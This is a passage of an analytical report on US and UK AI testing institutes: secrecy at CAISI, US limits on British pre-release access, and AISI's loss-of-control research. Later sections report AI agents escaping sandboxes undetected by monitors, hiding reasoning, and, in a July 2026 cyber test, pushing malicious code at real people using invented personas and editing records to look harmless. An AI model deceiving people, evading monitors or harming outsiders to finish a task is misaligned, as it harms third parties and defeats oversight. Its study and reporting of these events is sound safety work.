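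The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long, so either the detailed procedures are somewhere else or officials have a good deal of discretion. It also shows that the messages about early users began more than a month before the framework was complete, which means the administration was approving customers while it was still writing the rules.

The national-security claim is also hard to reconcile with what an official told Axios in August, which was that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The exemption the government now relies on applies only to classified information. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Protect Democracy points out that the June order called for secrecy only about the method for deciding which models count as covered.

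The government's grounds are its own legal position, which a judge could still reject. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on them by 6 November. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, but the records include nothing described that way.

### How much secrecy the work needs

Evaluators sometimes have to withhold their findings. If they reported that one model is unusually good at attacking a certain type of industrial controller, attackers would know which model to use. Publishing the exact wording of a successful jailbreak would help people repeat it before the company had a fix. The risk is greater when evaluators have tested a model with its safeguards removed, because their findings then describe what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

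The names of approved early users are sensitive too. The government says it drew them from confidential customer lists that the companies supplied for national-security purposes. A hostile intelligence service would like to know which firms have an unreleased hacking model. Companies might also share less with CAISI, which depends on voluntary agreements, if their customer lists or unfinished products appeared in public reports.

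These arguments support withholding some details, but not ending reports altogether. CAISI had already found ways to publish useful results without the dangerous parts. For example, it kept some test questions private and gave a developer its findings before releasing them to the public. AISI published results on GPT-5.5's hacking ability as recently as spring 2026.

The fear of helping attackers also does not explain well what was published in July. A report on the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which was about to become free to download, was arguably riskier than a similar report on a closed American model, whose developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts. Defenders' need for a warning was a good reason to publish the Kimi report, but they need warnings about American models too. The difference suggests that commercial or political interests may have played a part.

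Secrecy also hurts the quality of the work. Outside researchers learned CAISI's methods by reading its reports. They could see, for instance, that its estimate of DeepSeek's lag depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Without a public report, a mistake such as a badly configured test may go unnoticed until someone relies on the result. Reviewers with security clearances can catch some errors, but there are fewer of them and they may share the evaluators' assumptions.

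Without public reports, outsiders also can't see pressure on the institute. The Associated Press compared CAISI with the federal road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. If that agency stopped publishing on one manufacturer, buyers would notice. In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them. The public therefore depends more on what companies choose to report about their own models, now that the government's testers have stopped publishing.

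Protect Democracy also argues that the case is urgent, because each new model that goes through the framework means another decision made under undisclosed rules, and a court victory a year later would come too late for anyone to influence that decision. As the plaintiff, the group has an interest in stressing urgency, but new models do come out every few months, and lawsuits over federal records can take years.

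### Four kinds of independence

People who worry about CAISI's independence often have different kinds of influence in mind, and an institute can be free of one kind but heavily subject to another.

*Independence from companies* means that testers can report a fault even though the company lends them the model. CAISI has never had much formal protection for this independence because its agreements are voluntary, but its record is reasonable, as the DeepSeek price comparison showed. Companies with a stake in CAISI's results are among its main political supporters. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. This isn't evidence of capture, because a company has good reasons to want competent government testers, particularly if they report privately.

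CAISI's biggest loss in 2026 was its *independence from the president*. If the anonymous accounts are accurate, the White House removed one director, took over part of the management and now receives informal reports from staff. Each of these could have a harmless explanation, but together they give political appointees many chances to influence a finding. Dependence on the president can also undermine fair treatment of companies. An administration in a legal fight with one developer might want that developer's faults investigated thoroughly and a friendlier company's faults handled gently. There is no public evidence that this has happened at CAISI, but Allen's worry about favouritism is reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

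*Independence from security agencies* means that a civilian tester can disagree with the NSA or the Pentagon and have the disagreement count. The move towards the White House doesn't necessarily reduce that independence, because Kratsios and Cairncross run civilian offices, but other changes do. The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers, and in October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. A CAISI scientist who thinks a classified test is badly designed may have to argue with people who have more power over AI policy than anyone at the Commerce Department.

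*Independence in publication* means that staff can release a finding without asking permission from someone it might embarrass. CAISI had some of this independence in practice, though never by law, and had lost most of it by autumn. It matters because it also helps protect the other three kinds of independence. Outsiders can treat a missing report as a warning sign if an institute usually publishes on every major model, but if it publishes nothing, they can't tell a suppressed finding from ordinary confidentiality.

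A researcher who mainly wants to stay away from weapons would care most about the security agencies' role, and might not mind a White House adviser reading drafts. For someone who wants to be able to warn the public, the loss of publication is close to decisive.

### Proposed remedies

The most developed proposal is a bill that would put CAISI into law. The House science committee voted for it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it with support from both parties. The bill would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year, double its present budget, from 2027 to 2032.

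The bill had only cleared the committee at the end of June, and the full House and the Senate still had to pass it before the president could sign it. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law each year.

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted a higher figure and promised to settle it later. The committee broadly supported a larger CAISI but postponed the decisions on its funding and hiring cap.

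Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider draft that would combine CAISI's legal status with safety rules for frontier models and limits on many state AI laws. It could give CAISI more to do, but it could also delay that legal status, because members who agree about a testing centre may disagree strongly about overriding their own states' laws.

A statute would make it harder for a future president to abolish CAISI or redirect its work by memo. To restore the public reports, Congress would also have to require CAISI to publish at least a summary within some period after a model's release, and specify who may delay publication and on what grounds. Fixed terms for directors would address the separate problem that Burns faced.

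Questions from Congress have had less effect so far. Budd, a member of the president's party, argued in a June letter that open research helps American companies compete, which is an easier case to make to this White House than one about safety. More questions followed in August, and senators sent a letter in October. None of this had brought back regular reports by 8 November. Individual members can embarrass an agency by writing to it, but they can't compel an answer. A committee with subpoena power or control of the budget has more leverage.

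Calls for more money have wider support, including from OpenAI and members of both parties. Money would help CAISI test more models and keep a few people working on questions that take longer when urgent requests arrive, but it would do little to change who approves the reports. The bill's $20 million would leave CAISI with roughly a quarter of AISI's budget, while Obernolte's $100 million would give it more than AISI has.

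## The US request to withhold new models from British testers

After CAISI stopped publishing reports, outsiders who wanted a government's findings on American models had to rely mostly on AISI, which depended on American companies for access to the models. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped it.

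### From export controls to approved customers

The administration had been taking control of access to new models since June. Its 12 June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that the Commerce Department was concerned that users could get round the models' guardrails. The order was aimed at foreign users, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and probably could not check which users were foreign in that time.

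The department lifted the controls at the end of June, but by then it had shown that it could also cut off AISI's staff, because they work for a foreign government.

In July the administration turned its attention to which customers got early access. Anthropic had picked the early users of its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group called Daybreak. Two people told CNBC that the administration now dictated who got access, according to a repost of the CNBC article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the White House did not approve companies' releases. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both companies' partner lists needed government approval, though the White House called participation voluntary.

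These accounts can be reconciled, because a government can approve a model's first customers without formally approving its release. The 28 messages about approved early users, which the cyber director's office later refused to give Protect Democracy, support what CNBC's sources said.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. It has relaxed safeguards and was open only to approved partners. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given the model to American testers but not to AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

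Anthropic said that only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office said AISI still collaborated closely with Anthropic, but this didn't explain why AISI lacked the model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the news raised fears in Britain that the US government alone would review frontier models.

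### Which models were affected

Nobody has published the request, so the list of affected models comes from press reports and from AISI's own publications.

| Model | Launch | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Anthropic withheld it |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | AISI tested it around the time of its release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the request |
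| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the request |

The last two rows rely on *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which linked Politico's report to the models the two companies had launched two days before that report. Neither company confirmed the link.

Anthropic appears to have complied. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. OpenAI's response is harder to establish, because it had let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test Astra only three weeks earlier. The request did not stop AISI from publishing on a model it already had. On 28 September, while the request still stood, AISI published a new evaluation of Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks,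 which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The restriction may also have lasted longer than 17 days, because that count starts from Politico's report and the date of the request is unknown. If the White House had already asked Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, AISI's access was restricted for nearly six weeks.

AISI's staff can test a model after launch, as any customer can. But by then it is too late to report faults before the public gets the model, and customers don't get a version with reduced safeguards.

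### The American reasons

A senior administration official told Politico that the companies were American and that having the US review models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

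The claim about policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's record. According to the British government, AISI had the Mythos and Fable models before their release, and in 2024 the two institutes tested a Claude model together. The official could still be right if US agencies had already seen Mythos and Fable when AISI received them, but no one has said so publicly.

The security argument for the request is stronger. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. When a new model is even better at finding flaws, defenders benefit from using it before attackers do, and a government will want its own networks repaired first.

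But that is a better reason to delay a release than to delay AISI's tests. AISI's testers look for faults and report them to the developer. Withholding a model from them protects American networks only if they might leak it, or if another part of the British government might use the model or the testers' findings. No American official has publicly accused AISI of either. AISI might also find a weakness that the American testers missed.

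The request was also partly political. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which summarised the Telegraph's report of the reversal. AISI is a national body, but it has helped set up similar institutes in other countries and influenced their methods.

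### How access became a matter for diplomats

For most of AISI's existence, a developer could give it access to a model on terms the two sides agreed between themselves, and their governments had little reason to get involved.

That changed as models became good at breaking into computers. Officials started to treat these models like undisclosed software flaws, which are valuable to whoever learns of them first. A developer can't easily decide alone to send such a model to a foreign government. US officials have to judge how far they trust their British counterparts, who now have to ask them for access they used to get from the company.

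AISI's partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre gives an ally some reason to trust the institute with a sensitive model. But the centre is part of GCHQ, so sharing a model with AISI can also look like sharing it with a state that has its own hackers. The work that brings AISI's researchers closer to security officials may therefore make other governments more careful about what they share with those researchers.

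Once access is a favour between governments, their other disagreements can affect it. Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Burnham told the General Assembly that week that frontier AI companies were a "multiplier of risk" and that Britain could be an honest broker between competing national interests. Trump had called talk of AI risks a hoax. Nothing public connects this disagreement to the request, but a researcher at AISI could now lose access to a model because of a dispute unrelated to the research.

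### Why AISI had so little leverage

AISI has no legal power over developers, so it has to persuade them to cooperate. It offers free, skilled testing, and its approval of their openness helps their reputation. These benefits were enough for the leading companies as long as the US government did not object.

The US government has far more to offer and to threaten. By September Anthropic had been through the export order and was still fighting the Pentagon's ban in court. It lost its Washington case the day after Politico's report appeared. A company in that position would probably accept an informal request to make a foreign institute wait, even if it valued the institute's work. OpenAI had fewer disputes with the administration, but it too had recently agreed to limit a release at the government's request.

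AISI also can't easily turn to other suppliers, because nearly all the most capable models are American. It can download Chinese open-weight models, but these are some months behind, and it can learn little from them about dangers that appear first in a closed American model.

### The reversal

The British government responded mildly in public, and any pressure it put on Washington was private. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on 25 September, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Three days later Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour Party's conference that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and that countries needed to build up their defences.

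In October, developers could again give Britain early access without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's report. Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately commented. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed part of the report, announcing that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

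This is good evidence that AISI had regained access to at least some models, but it doesn't show on what terms. The announcement named no models, so we don't know whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. US agencies may also still get access first. Claude Opus 5.5 and the two new GPT-6 models had been out for almost three weeks, so if AISI received them only in October, its findings came too late to affect their release.

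The reason for the reversal is also unclear. Reuters saw a softer American attitude to international safety work and noted that Trump's AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. A more mundane explanation is that the White House had asked for a delay until it finished its own review, which it had now done. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the news a big win for Britain but expected a fight over the international regulation the British government was preparing to propose.

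### Ways to secure access

The Commons business committee listed AISI's lack of a legal right to test models before release as one of the gaps. Parliament could create that right and enforce it by banning a company from selling a model in Britain if it refused testing. The threat would put some pressure on a company whose product had millions of British users, but it would have been useless for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain.

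An access law could also conflict with US export controls. If the United States used them to forbid the transfer, the developer would have to either break American law or leave the British market, which would deprive British businesses of the model. Even without such a conflict, a developer that now lends testers a version with reduced safeguards and answers their questions might send only what the law required.

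These are good reasons to draft such a law carefully, but they don't defeat the case for it. As far as anyone has reported, the September request was not a legal order. A company with a British legal duty would have had a respectable reason to tell the White House that it couldn't comply. Without such a law, AISI could appeal only to the companies' goodwill.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI make itself less dependent on early access by helping to build Britain's market for AI assurance, in which independent firms check AI systems for buyers. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, could become the standard tool. The institute could also help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. The government estimates that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

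They also want AISI to work with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, on one or two large research problems. One candidate is verifying developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Another is finding a way to identify AI agents and trace what they do. AISI could do much of this work without US permission.

The proposal has drawbacks, some of which Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge. Building a market goes beyond AISI's present remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen that remit. AISI could also spread its technical staff too thinly. The work doesn't replace early testing, because a certified British firm that examines a model after its release can't warn the developer beforehand. Researchers who joined AISI to study the most capable models might also find helping to certify suppliers a poor substitute.

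A treaty or a narrower agreement with the United States could address the American side directly, for example by committing Washington to let AISI have new models at the same time as CAISI. But the Trump administration would have to want such a commitment, and it has reportedly warned G20 members against new global rules. American negotiators would probably also insist on an exception for national security, which is the reason they would give for withholding a model like Mythos 5.1.

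Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to make AI a central subject. Narayan told the Labour conference that he hoped the presidency would produce an "architecture of principles". Agreed principles might make a future refusal more embarrassing, but they wouldn't require anyone to hand over a model.

### The government's position on legislation

According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government still wanted existing regulators to handle AI risks in their own sectors. By October the tone had changed, with Narayan (2026) promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to use every power available and to "legislate wherever necessary".

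The specific commitments were much smaller. On the same day, 12 October, the government said it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI. The government also said it would look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. None of the main measures gave AISI a right to demand models. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough.

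Others in Parliament want to go further. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI in late October as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reported that on 4 December the chair of Parliament's technology committee was still calling for urgent regulation, this time because of warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption.

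### AISI at the centre of government

The government announced Jade Leung's two new roles on 23 September, the day before Politico's report. Leung now helps to oversee AISI as its vice-chair and is security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which coordinates AI policy. A worrying test result can therefore quickly reach people who can act on it.

But Leung had an even more direct connection before the appointment. The Cabinet Office said she was giving up her full-time posts, at AISI and as the prime minister's adviser, for personal reasons, and would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government had not yet chosen her successor as adviser. The appointment therefore preserved a connection that might otherwise have ended.

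The measures of 12 October probably did more for AISI's influence. Under them, AISI is to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on planning how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which the government expects could spread faster and more widely than those it is used to handling. Loss of control was also named among the risks that ministers might address through the cyber bill. If the plans for reporting near misses succeed, they could give AISI the information about real incidents that it seemed to lack in March.

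The government also extended two pilots in which frontier models had helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in its own systems. Narayan, who had recently joined the cabinet, said AISI would have a significant role in shaping a common international understanding of technical standards.

All this brings AISI's findings closer to ministers and to the people who defend government networks, but there is less sign that it brings them closer to the armed forces. The Cabinet Office published the October measures jointly with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department. The Ministry of Defence was not one of the publishers. The measures concern civilian services and government systems, so they directly offered little to a researcher who hopes to influence how the army uses AI.

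The effect on AISI's independence is mixed. AISI kept the freedom to publish, which CAISI had lost, and its report on Astra was unwelcome to a company whose cooperation it badly needed that week. But ministers had now negotiated for access to American models and announced the result as an achievement. If AISI found that one of those models was dangerous and that its developer had released it anyway, publishing the finding could annoy Washington and put access to the next model at risk. Officials could ask AISI to wait until after a summit or to give the finding to the White House first, and staff who wanted to keep testing might agree without being ordered to.

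AISI's new role in standards adds to this pressure, because an institute that helps the government negotiate needs good relations with the other side. Its directors can write to the prime minister directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), but publishing a finding that could upset an agreement the prime minister had just made would be harder.

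## Loss-of-control research after the turn to security

De Zoete and Burnikell's letter warned the prime minister about loss of control, the danger a security institute might seem most likely to neglect, because security agencies are used to human adversaries.

In Britain, the public evidence points the other way, because AISI has published much more on loss of control since it took its new name in February 2025. CAISI has published little directly on the subject, and it is hard to tell how much work it does on it in private.

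### AISI's output before and after

The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept loss of control in its written plans after the renaming, but its output is a better guide to how much attention the subject gets. Its blog listed 97 posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The counts below are based on their titles and summaries.

| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in total | 25 | 72 |
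| Posts mainly about loss of control | 1 | 17 |
| Share | 4% | 24% |

The one earlier post, from August 2024, announced work on safety cases for loss of control and autonomy. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Some posts are hard to classify, such as one about interviews on whether AI could automate AI research, but reclassifying a few would not reverse the result. The share was also steady, at 7 of 31 posts in the rest of 2025 and 10 of 41 in 2026, so AISI was not just finishing old projects.

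Seven of the later posts were mainly about how well models hack, and two were about biology. AISI keeps most of its biology work secret, so comparing the two counts is unfair. The number of posts is also a poor measure of staff or money, since one post may report a week's work by two people and another a year's work by twenty.

AISI's research covers most of what safety researchers mean by loss of control. In spring 2025 the institute released RepliBench, which measures the abilities a model would need to copy itself to other machines. Several of its posts deal with "control", meaning monitors and restrictions intended to limit the damage even if a model is misaligned. In December 2025 it compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2026 it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the software containers that confine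 them, and a study of whether models would sabotage safety research.

The labels on the posts suggest which teams did this. "Safety Cases" appeared on three posts, none after February 2025. "Control" first appeared that April, and "Model Transparency" in May 2026. The red team's six posts up to October 2025 were about safeguards, open-weight models and poisoned training data. Six of its next seven were about models that cheat or act against people's intentions, or about the monitors meant to catch them. If the name change had led staff to focus on human adversaries, the red team should have moved in the opposite direction.

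AISI also gave out more money for alignment. In October 2024 it invited bids for grants of up to £200,000 on "systemic" safety, which is mostly about how society copes with AI. It announced 20 winners in April 2025, so that round cost at most £4 million. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a coalition whose funding had reached £27 million, including money from partners. The projects would get an average of £450,000 each if they used all of that, though they may not.

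### Harder to oversee

The institute's most worrying results on this subject are about monitoring. Developers can't yet guarantee that an AI agent will behave as intended, so they commonly use a second model to monitor it. The monitor checks the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works through a problem.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities to assess how this kind of oversight might weaken. AISI then tracked the question in its tests of new models. On 2 December it announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) added that some were weakening "faster than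 we anticipated".

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives results from a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. This matters even if the model is only doing mathematics, because a monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

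In another test, researchers told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measured how well models can do this when asked, not how often they do it in normal use.

The third test measured how often models could escape undetected from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

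The 45% figure is easy to misread because it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off, in the weakest of the sandboxes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. An even newer model, from a developer AISI did not name, scored 32%, so the trend is not smooth. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

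This research would matter to an intelligence agency that runs AI agents on its own networks, since it would need to know whether its monitors still work. The test of a pre-release Mythos 5.2 shows that AISI again had access to some unreleased Anthropic models after the September dispute with Washington.

### The July 2026 cyber test

The clearest case of a model acting against AISI's intentions came from a security test. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new simulated practice network with an older one. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in the network.

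According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had open access to the internet because a human attacker would have it too. The developers' cyber filters were off, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

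One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had left behind, although each run was supposed to be independent.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects and GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help clear up what the agents had left. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

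This was misalignment, but only partly loss of control, which also requires that people can't reliably correct or stop the system. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and shut down every run within an hour, so the agents were easy to stop once people knew. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been monitoring the test in a way that would have caught it earlier.

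### How much of it was AISI's fault

AISI accepted much of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits. Very hard or impossible tasks probably make models more likely to break rules. But agents also broke rules in some runs where the instructions were correct, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

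The AI Security Institute (AISI) had also had a warning from an earlier cyber test, which it described on 21 July, a week before the alert. A setup error had made that test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a separate security alert but did no damage. The test had the same combination of an impossible task and a route to the internet.

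Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access. Given the unrestricted access and missing filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". This is a fair criticism of the test, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the model's behavior, because a human tester with the same tools and incomplete instructions would normally know not to deceive a stranger.

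AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reported that the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its testing. The incident therefore delayed AISI's most sensitive cyber work by about two months.

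### The replays

AISI's staff then tried to find out why it had happened. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in a simulator with no internet connection and ran ten models through it 225 times each.

The researchers started each replay from a summary of the task. On long tasks, agents run out of room for their history, so the software has the model write a summary and continue from it. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people. They replaced these with neutral wording, then added up to 16 clarifications to test whether better information would stop the attack.

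Across all the replays, models kept attacking, or preparing to attack, 42% of the time. Mythos 5 did so most consistently, and sometimes carried on even when the summary made clear that the maintainer was real and off limits. The researchers also asked the models directly whether the attack would harm a real person. Mythos 5 often answered yes in the same situations where it went on to attack. Only Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never continued the attack.

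When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the person was simulated and gave bad reasons. For example, it pointed to a project file meant for an AI coding tool, although many real programmers have one. It also treated a clock showing 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers collected 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on.

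Järviniemi and colleagues call this "a form of 'motivated reasoning'". Their best guess is that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, and so favoured whatever conclusions made finishing acceptable. They admit the evidence is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

If an agent reasons that its target is fake, a monitor that reads this reasoning might also treat the target as fake and raise no alarm. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's similar incidents for this reason.

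Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader test with 100 invented scenarios to find out whether the July case was a fluke. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the limits of its task.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
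| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The July case was clearly not a fluke, but the low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, and seldom because the attack was wrong or out of bounds. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past those obstacles. That would fit the rise from 0% to 7% to 32% across three OpenAI models. Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so its real rate could be higher.

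Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. They may have behaved well because they suspected a test, and these results can't show whether they would behave as well otherwise. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning stated that the results from its tools were made up, so it might have acted differently on a real network.

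Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI at its launch in September, but the table shows that Järviniemi and colleagues had test results for it by 6 November.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic agreed with AISI about what happened, but its emphasis changed over time. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's August statement stressed the need for a wider conversation about how to test capable agents safely, which put the emphasis on the testers. By October, the company was much more critical of its own model. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

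Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) still notes that the internet access was deliberate and that the filters on its generally available models were off. AISI says the same, so neither point is really in dispute.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about the newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the disagreement as being over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the models' behavior. AISI is more cautious because it won't credit training without ruling out awareness. Anthropic knows more about how it trained the models, but it has a product to sell. This sort of disagreement is a good reason to have a tester who doesn't work for the developer.

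### Security tests as a source of evidence and of risk

The July case weakens the argument that security work and loss-of-control work compete for the same people. A routine cyber test turned into AISI's most detailed public study of why a model disobeys. The cyber specialists built the network, and alignment researchers then examined the transcripts.

Other companies' incidents fit the pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cyber tests built by one partner. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from other kinds of work, and found nothing else as serious.

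Security tests may be revealing the problem, causing it, or both. They reveal it because they give a model a difficult goal, powerful tools and a long time to work, and because people read the logs afterwards. They also help cause it, because an agent told to break into a computer has an obvious reason to attack something, unlike one sorting invoices, and because testers switch off the filters that would normally block such actions.

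This is strong evidence that current models will sometimes deceive real people to finish a task, but weak evidence about how often they would do so in an office. Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that their results extend beyond cyber tests. A military network might resemble the test more than an office does, because some agents there would have hostile targets and permission to attack them.

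This is also uncomfortable for AISI, a government body set up to reduce the risk from AI agents, because it exposed the public to some of them. The better testers get at drawing out a model's full abilities, the more damage they can do by accident. The risk in this case came from an ordinary defensive test, whereas researchers who want to avoid harming anyone tend to think about weapons.

### Publishing its own failure

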